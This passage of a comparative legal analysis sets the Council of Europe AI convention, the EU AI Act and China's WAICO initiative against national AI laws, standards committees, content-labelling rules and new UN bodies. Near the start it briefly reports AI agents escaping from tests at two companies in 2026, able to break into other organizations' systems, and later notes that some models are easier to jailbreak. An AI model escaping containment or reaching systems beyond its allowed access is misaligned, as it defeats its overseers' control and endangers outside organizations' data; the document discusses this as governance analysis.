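The European Convention on Human Rights covers much of what both texts leave out. It has no general exemption for national security, so governments have to show that an interference with privacy is lawful and necessary. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards. Someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's AI could make a similar argument in Strasbourg if she found out about it, but people in most WAICO countries have no such court.

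The Convention covers more research than the Act does. The AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may fall outside the Act, because the companies had not placed them on the market. The Convention exempts research unless the testing could interfere with rights, so it would seem to cover a test in which an agent could break into other organizations' systems and perhaps read personal data there. Article 25 also requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research. Had the Convention been in force, governments would have had a forum for discussing the escapes, but no new power over the companies.

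### Sovereignty against human rights

The sharpest conflict in values is between the EU's bans and China's emphasis on sovereignty. The EU prohibits social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Council of Europe convention requires governments to adopt measures that seek to protect courts, elections and people's ability to form opinions freely, and its preamble opposes AI-aided surveillance and censorship that violate human rights law. WAICO's members are to treat one another as sovereign equals, according to Chinese state media, and each government decides which uses of AI to allow at home.

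Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, in the CEIAS collection, traces this emphasis to "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet and information within its borders. He regards it as largely unconstrained by human rights law. The week WAICO launched, China presented a position paper to a UN forum on digital security that promoted cyber sovereignty and each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies. Caster believes this means deferring to state control of information.

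He may well be right about the politics, but a clash of values does not by itself create a conflict of legal duties. Under the strict definition that the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks gave in 1953, two treaties conflict if a state bound by both cannot comply with both at the same time. Sovereignty leaves a government free to score its citizens but does not oblige it to, so a WAICO member could ban social scoring without violating the published principles.

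Other lawyers use a wider definition, under which treaties also conflict if one undermines the purpose of the other. Such a conflict is easier to imagine. If WAICO trained police to track demonstrators with facial recognition in a state that belonged to both WAICO and the Convention, the training would undermine the Convention's purpose even if nobody ordered the police to use it. Nothing published suggests that WAICO plans such courses, but the official summaries do not rule them out.

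China's 2023 initiative opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The Convention also aims to protect public debate, but it protects individuals, including from their own government, while the initiative protects states from foreigners. For example, a ministry that flooded its own citizens' social media with AI-written praise would not be interfering in another country's affairs, but it could well put its state in breach of the Convention.

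### Georgia and Serbia

Georgia, the only country to have signed both treaties, is the obvious test, though neither binds it yet.

If both treaties bound Georgia, it would owe the duties in the Council of Europe convention to Norway, for example, and those in the WAICO agreement to China. If those duties conflicted, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would not settle which to follow, because under its rules each pair of states is bound by the treaty that both have joined. Georgia would have to breach one treaty and would be responsible to the other state for doing so. It could not protect itself with a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty, because Article 34 of the Council of Europe convention allows only one, for federal states. Article 27 lets parties keep applying earlier agreements among themselves, but only if at least two of them share the agreement,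 and no other party to the convention would have joined the WAICO agreement.

That would matter only if WAICO demanded something the AI convention forbids. Georgia and Belarus are both WAICO signatories. If WAICO had a strict rule against using AI to interfere in other members' affairs, Belarus could complain about Belarusian journalists in Tbilisi who use AI to translate and adapt their reports for readers at home. Georgia would break the rule if it refused to shut them down, but shutting them down would probably violate their freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The conflict would be more with that older treaty than with the AI convention, whose article on democratic processes concerns each party's own democracy.

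No such rule appears in the published summaries, and Chinese state media have said that members will face no unnecessary constraints, which suggests that there isn't one. Georgia therefore seems able to comply with both treaties. How well it protects rights will depend on its government, whichever treaties it joins.

Serbia's position is harder because it has joined WAICO, and joining the EU would make the AI Act directly applicable there. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reports that the government approved talks on WAICO's founding agreement in June 2026, citing joint research and shared experience. A working group has also been drafting a Serbian AI law. NALED's *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, a Serbian business association's summary of the draft, lists alignment with international rules, primarily the AI Act, among the law's aims. The draft may still change.

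Belgrade's cameras show how the two commitments could coexist. The Serbian capital bought a Huawei surveillance system that can recognise faces. After public protest, the government withdrew draft police laws in 2021 and 2022 that would have regulated such technology. If Serbia joined the EU, its police could use live facial recognition only within the Act's exceptions. WAICO's published aims would not oblige Serbia to use the cameras more freely.

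Accession would still change what Serbia could do inside WAICO. The EU treaties protect the rights that other countries hold under a new member's earlier agreements, but require the member to remove any incompatibility with EU law. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Portugal for failing to adjust or end old shipping agreements with non-EU countries. If WAICO's agreement turned out to be incompatible, Serbia might have to leave, so it would matter whether the agreement lets members withdraw.

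Product testing, rather than human rights, is the most likely source of a real conflict. China's 2025 action plan proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. If WAICO made this compulsory, Serbia would have to accept a Malaysian laboratory's approval of X-ray software. If Serbia joined the EU, it could not accept that approval unless the laboratory was also approved under EU rules, which normally requires an agreement between the EU and Malaysia.

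Serbia would also lose some freedom to vote. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Greece had broken EU law by sending its own proposal on ship security to the International Maritime Organization, because the EU already had common rules on the subject. By the same reasoning, a Serbian delegate in Shanghai would have to take the EU's position into account when promoting new AI standards. This restriction makes WAICO less attractive to existing EU members.

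### A Chinese open-weight model in the EU

A company's duties do not depend on its government's treaties. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, publishes a new model's weights online in the course of business and people in the EU can download them, it has placed the model on the EU market, even if it charges nothing. The AI Act then applies, and WAICO cannot waive or add to the company's duties under it.

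China has accepted the principle behind this. Under its 2023 initiative, anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad should strictly obey the host country's laws and accept its jurisdiction. In his July speech in Shanghai, printed in the Communist Party's newspaper, 人民日报 (2026), Xi Jinping encouraged open source and sharing but did not suggest that open models should be free of foreign law.

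The AI Act exempts developers of open models from its documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative in the EU, but not from its duties on copyright and training content. To qualify, the licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply these conditions strictly, excluding licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

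Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. The compute threshold alone could miss some strong Chinese models, because their developers have learned to train with less compute. By outside estimates, training DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took roughly a third of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and Kimi K3 looks like a natural candidate.

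The tests that the Act requires for such models would probably be useful. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. Testing would come late, however, if the weights were already public. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but could not remove the copies already on people's computers. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, though a company that wanted to sell there would have a reason to pay.

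Some developers avoid these duties by excluding Europe from their licences. Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. If a European firm built a product on such a model and sold it in the EU, it would count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines and take on all of a provider's duties. It would probably also be breaking the licence.

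China does object to some laws that apply abroad. In 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws that wrongly stop Chinese firms from trading with third countries. These rules aim mainly at measures such as American sanctions, and do not obviously fit an EU law on products for EU users. The AI Act's rule on output is closer to the kind of law China objects to, since it can cover a firm in Shenzhen that sells no software in the EU. But such a firm has sold a service to a European client, so China's own principle would also support EU jurisdiction. China's 2021 law on personal information likewise covers foreign companies that offer products or services to people in China.

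The rules come closest to a true conflict when the EU's AI Office asks a Chinese company for information. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose their business licence. The AI Office seems likely to count as such a body, in which case a Chinese developer would need the Chinese government's approval to hand over training records. Without approval, the developer could be penalized in China if it complied with the request and fined in Europe if it did not.

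Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has already argued under a different EU law that Chinese law prevented it from handing over emails on servers in China. The Commission had raided its offices in the Netherlands and Poland in 2024 as part of an investigation of foreign subsidies. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand for the emails. In January 2025 China's commerce ministry concluded that the EU's subsidy investigations were a barrier to trade, objecting among other things to how broadly the Commission demanded information.

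Open weights make such a clash less likely, because evaluators can download the model and test it without asking anyone in China for access. They would still depend on the developer, and possibly on Beijing, for records of how it trained the model and what went wrong during training.

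## Signs of convergence in national laws, technical standards and the UN

A Chinese developer that receives a request for training records from the AI Office may have to break either European or Chinese law. If AI rules are converging, such conflicts should become rarer, because governments will increasingly ask developers for the same things. Some similarities between AI laws matter much more than others, however. Two countries may both regulate "high-risk" systems but apply the term to different software. Even if they impose the same duty on the same software, one may fine offenders millions of euros and the other $130.

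### Kazakhstan and Vietnam

Both countries adopted AI laws a few months before they signed the WAICO agreement, and both laws sort AI by risk, as the AI Act does.

Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). It was the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, 2026). Owners classify their own systems as minimal, medium or high risk. *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, from AIPPI, an association of intellectual property lawyers, lists several prohibited uses that the EU also bans, including manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring. But the Kazakh ban on social scoring exempts cases that legislation allows, so parliament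 could authorise a government scoring scheme by statute. The EU's ban has no such exception.

Kazakhstan left out most of the AI Act's procedures for checking compliance. Its law has 31 articles, according to Mondaq's summary, compared with 113 in the Act. Government bodies may keep "trust lists" of high-risk systems whose owners have carried out an audit, but participation is voluntary. The penalties are small. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a person who misleads others by not disclosing AI-generated content faces a fine of 64,875 tenge, about $130, for a first offence.

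Vietnam followed the EU more closely. Its parliament passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of its concepts as "lifted" from the AI Act. The text supports this. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives providers and deployers separate duties. Before launching a high-risk system, a provider must manage the risks, check the data, keep documentation and logs, design the system for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. Most providers may do this assessment themselves.

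Vietnam's rules resemble the EU's less closely in which systems they treat as high-risk. A government decision that took effect on 15 August 2026 lists 46 systems in six sectors, 31 of them in transport, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Neither employment nor policing is among the six. Credit scoring is on the list, but only where the software decides on loans without a credit officer's independent approval. A bank in Vietnam can therefore avoid the high-risk duties by having an officer independently approve each loan, which would not exempt a bank in the EU. Seven of the systems concern ethnic and religious affairs, a category that is not on the EU's list. They include software that approves or rejects applications without an official's review.

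Vietnam's prohibitions also differ from the AI Act's. Its law bans manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but not social scoring or live facial recognition. It prohibits fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, wording that a government could use against critics as well as fraudsters. The law usually requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims for damage, even if everyone followed the rules. The AI Act has no such rule, and in 2025 the Commission dropped its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

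Vietnam's law puts much more emphasis on development than the AI Act does. It sets up a national AI fund and requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, observes that most governments pursue the same broad aims, from preventing harm to industrial policy, but rank them differently. A government can therefore model its risk rules on the EU's and still join WAICO for reasons of industrial strategy.

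The penalties are the least settled part of Vietnam's system. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported that an earlier draft had an "unacceptable" risk tier and fines of up to 2% of revenue. The final law has neither and leaves the size of fines to the government. index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND* describes a separate draft for the digital technology industry, which would cap fines for an organization at about $8,000. If the cap for AI is similar, a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to do the conformity assessment.

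Vietnam, a WAICO signatory, largely took its duties for high-risk AI systems from the EU, but it will apply them to new systems from March 2027, nine months before the EU does.

### Brazil's bill and South Korea's act

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved an AI bill in December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the bill went to the lower house on 17 March 2025. The house planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not, and by 21 August it had set no new date, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. If the lower house changes the bill significantly, the Senate must vote again, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*.

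Brazil's AI bill bans systems of "excessive risk" and regulates high-risk ones. According to the consultancy Brownpipe, the banned systems include autonomous weapons, which the EU AI Act does not cover because it excludes military uses. The senators took social media algorithms off the high-risk list. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* lists fines of up to 50 million reais (about $8 million) or 2% of annual revenue, which would give Brazil the most severe penalties of the four countries considered here.

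Brazil already has substantial binding law without the bill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 18 binding provisions there, more than anywhere else in its sample except the EU, which has 26. One Brazilian instrument, from the council that administers the country's courts, covers subjects from risk assessment to incident reports, but only for the courts' own use of AI. The study found that four pending bills, in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, were the only texts outside the EU that would legally require evaluation, systemic risk assessment and incident reporting from providers. Brazil and Kenya have signed the WAICO agreement, but Chile and Nigeria have not. South Africa, another signatory, was the only place in the sample with nothing on any subject the study examined.

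South Korea belongs to none of the three initiatives. It did not take part in the Convention's negotiations and so cannot sign yet, and it is not on SESEC's list of WAICO countries. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that this made Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law in operation. Like the EU, Korea regulates both powerful models and sensitive uses. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that "high-performance" systems need safety measures, separate duties apply to "high-impact" systems, and one system can fall into both classes. The act has no list of banned practices.

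Korea's test for powerful models is also much narrower than the EU's. The compute threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and the model must also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally have systemic-risk duties in the EU but no equivalent duties in Korea. Korea's figure matches the one in California's 2025 law on frontier models, so any convergence on this point is with American rather than EU rules.

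Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has suspended them for a year (Park, 2026). Yoo adds that the suspension will last at least a year and also covers investigations. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider is several hundred times higher than Korea's. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for lawyers, contrasts Korea's "minimal enforcement" with extensive government evaluations before launch in the EU, but it overstates the difference, because most European providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Korean start-ups still found Korea's rules burdensome and vague, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

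| Country | Status | Risk classes | Highest known fine | Main differences from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | In force since 18 January 2026 | Minimal, medium, high | About $130 for an individual's first offence; businesses have separate rates | Voluntary audits; exception to the social scoring ban |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | Low, medium, high | For the government to set | No hiring or policing on the high-risk list; no ban on social scoring |
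| Brazil | Bill, awaiting a vote in August 2026 | Excessive (banned), high and lower | 50 million reais or 2% of revenue | Would ban autonomous weapons |
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 | High-impact uses; high-performance models | About $20,000, suspended for at least a year | No bans; a threshold ten times higher for models |

Two WAICO signatories and one outsider have passed risk-based laws, and Vietnam's duties for high-risk systems resemble the EU's. This is reasonable evidence that WAICO membership has little effect on the kind of law a country passes, as the convergence reading predicts. However, none of these countries has yet shown that a large company would lose much by ignoring its law.

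### How much of this is the EU's influence

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world through the size of its market. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast both for parts of the AI Act. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, another early forecast, predicted a more limited effect.

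The later evidence is mixed. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Washington policy centre CEPA, found that Peru had laws resembling the AI Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. That count omits Kazakhstan and Vietnam, so it now looks too low. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) searched AI developers' privacy policies for signs of the AI Act's influence. It found that only Mistral, a European company, mentioned the Act explicitly, and only in a supplementary document, while terms from the EU's data protection law were common. This is limited evidence, because developers would not record their safety tests in privacy policies. Companies may also find it easier to treat Europe separately under the AI Act than under data protection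 law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports the argument that a developer can sell one model everywhere and add the European paperwork only for European customers. It also cites the opposing view that the Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. If so, people outside the EU also benefit from measures that developers take to satisfy the AI Office.

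Similar laws do not prove influence either. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from one another. Korea's law fits the experimentalist account better, since it shares the Act's structure but sets its own threshold.

The EU's hesitation could weaken its example. In May 2025, Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* warned that deregulation might erode the EU's credibility in setting norms. In October, *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from India's Takshashila Institution, suggested that the race between the great powers had already reversed the Brussels effect. Events since then only partly support this. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, but three weeks later Vietnam's parliament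 still passed its own version of the Act. Vietnam did drop revenue-based fines from its draft, but no published evidence connects that decision with the EU's delay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it too early to judge how the EU's and Korea's requirements will affect companies' risk management.

### Why the EU's technical standards ran late

Laws that require a provider to reduce risk rarely specify how much may remain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how anyone could verify it. Engineers on standards committees have to work out much of this themselves, so two laws with nearly identical wording could lead to quite different products.

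In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations, to write standards for the requirements on high-risk AI systems, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission checks each finished standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

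The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. It had begun work before legislators finished the Act, so its experts were drafting standards for a text that was still changing. National delegations, whose members are mostly unpaid for this work, decide by consensus. They also had to turn fundamental rights into requirements a laboratory could check, which committees used to writing standards for products such as electrical plugs and lifts had seldom attempted. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip a final vote where possible, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, published in August 2026, still described the standards as yet to be adopted.

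### The committee where China and Europe both sit

International standards for AI come mainly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that the two main international standards bodies set up in 2017. It held its first meeting in Beijing the following April. Its members are national standards bodies, so China, Germany, France and the United States each have one vote. The committee has agreed on guidance for managing risk and a common vocabulary for AI, which European and Chinese experts can both use.

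Its best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage its AI, with policies, responsibilities, risk reviews and audits. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it, and China has adopted it as a national standard. In the EU, however, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that certification does not give a provider the presumption of conformity, because only European harmonised standards do. Another reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organization's own objectives, while the AI Act requires the provider to protect the people its product affects. A bank with a well-run system for managing AI might still use a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly.

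A company in Hangzhou with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore save some work in Europe by reusing many of the documents, but the certificate cannot replace the European assessment. That would change only if the European bodies adopted international standards that cover the Act's requirements. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* described that possibility and the political tension that hinders it.

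WAICO's announced role in harmonising standards could help or hinder this. Only national bodies can vote in SC 42, but WAICO could seek liaison status, which would let it comment on drafts, and its members could agree on positions beforehand. An ISO draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 40 countries voted, eleven votes against would stop a draft. A coordinated WAICO group could therefore block standards much more easily than it could push its own through, though many of its signatories would first have to join the committee, perhaps with WAICO paying for their experts.

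Governments can also recognise one another's paperwork without agreeing on a common standard. Vietnam's April 2026 decree on its AI law accepts equivalent international documentation standards, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The law also encourages mutual recognition of conformity assessments. A Dutch manufacturer of surgical robots might be able to use part of its EU documentation in Vietnam.

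### Labelling AI-generated content

China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular services. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and rules on deepfakes in January 2023. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" in its output, a political test that the AI Act does not have. If the service could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithm. Yao describes a national AI safety framework, now in its second version, which classifies risks but is guidance rather than law.

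Chinese and European rules are most alike on labelling. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and these took effect on 1 September, eleven months before Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

| Question | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds a hidden mark? | The company providing the service, as metadata that identifies it and numbers the content | The provider, in any machine-readable form that works reliably |
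| Who adds a visible label? | The same company, on text, voices, faces and scenes that could mislead | Professional users, on deepfakes and some text of public interest |
| What must private users do? | Declare AI-generated content when they post it | Nothing, if the use is purely personal |
| What must online platforms do? | Check for marks and label posts | Nothing under the AI Act |
| May people remove the marks? | No, if they do so maliciously | The Act has no general ban |
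| What is the highest fine? | The measures set none, and refer to other laws | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

A compulsory Chinese technical standard specifies how to label AI-generated content. On an image, the label's text must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A label at the start of a video must stay visible for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code. The EU AI Act leaves such details to the voluntary code and to the companies.

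Suppose a student uses an app to make a realistic video of a flood in her city and posts it for fun. In Chengdu, the app labels the video and adds metadata to the file, and she must declare that it is AI-generated. The platform reads the metadata and adds its own notice. If the metadata is missing, the platform must mark the video as possibly AI-generated if she has declared it, or as suspected of being AI-generated if it only detects traces of AI. In Lyon, the app must put a hidden mark in the file, but the student need not declare that the video is AI-generated, and the AI Act does not require the platform to look for the mark. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, but labelling deepfakes is only one suggested measure, so her friends in Lyon might still see no label.

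The Chinese system probably informs viewers better, but it also makes some users easier to trace. A user can ask for a version without a visible label, and the company must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The record helps to trace fraudsters, and would equally help to trace someone who made a satirical video of an official.

The Chinese and EU marking rules do not conflict. A company could build both marks into one product, because one file can carry the metadata China requires and whatever mark a European regulator accepts. The metadata alone might not be enough in Europe, because it disappears when someone takes a screenshot. The first draft of the EU's code, from December 2025, therefore combined metadata with an invisible watermark. China's measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

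Other countries are adopting similar labelling rules. Vietnam's law follows the EU in requiring a hidden mark from the provider and a visible notice from the deployer, and in applying a softer rule to artistic works. Kazakhstan requires both a machine-readable marker and a clear disclosure on any AI-generated image, video, recording or text, a scope closer to China's. Korea also requires labels. Of all the rules compared here, labelling is the best example of convergence in duties, perhaps because a label costs little and no government has much reason to oppose it. Labelling also involves no judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

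### The UN's Dialogue and Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that are relevant to every country, whichever other AI agreements or organizations it has joined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss its findings. The two bodies' tasks include sharing good practice, making AI rules work together and reporting on major incidents, according to *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Neither body can make rules. The founding resolution limits both to non-military AI, and the Panel's reports should inform policy without prescribing it.

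The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Participants in the first Dialogue, held in Geneva that July, discussed the Panel's preliminary findings, and Yao expects more detailed assessments to follow. The meeting did not produce a treaty or common rules.

The EU, the Council of Europe and China each describe the UN's role in a way that does not require them to change their own project. At the Geneva meeting, the EU presented its risk-based rules as experience others could learn from. The Council of Europe's treaty does not mention the two UN bodies because it predates them, but its preamble refers to the UN's main human rights texts. Article 25 encourages parties to help other states act in line with the treaty and join it, so the Council of Europe pursues a global role by adding parties to its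 own treaty.

China puts the most emphasis on the UN. Supporting the UN is one of WAICO's three areas of work, and Yao calls the UN the principal channel for global governance. Li Yan, of a Chinese state-linked institute for international relations, describes it in a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) in Shanghai as the most universal and authoritative platform. But China's practice has been less consistent. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India, adopted a declaration that, in Yao's summary, rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and kept the UN at the centre. Less than three weeks later, Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Seven BRICS members have since signed its agreement.

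Incident reports would be a practical test of whether the UN can bring rules closer together. Vietnam requires a first report on urgent incidents within 72 hours and on other serious ones within five working days. The EU's rules for high-risk systems normally allow up to 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread harm. Both sets of rules cover deaths and serious damage to health or property, but Vietnam's also count disruption of public order. Governments could agree on a core definition of an incident without giving up their other rules, which would make it much easier for the Panel to compare incidents across countries.
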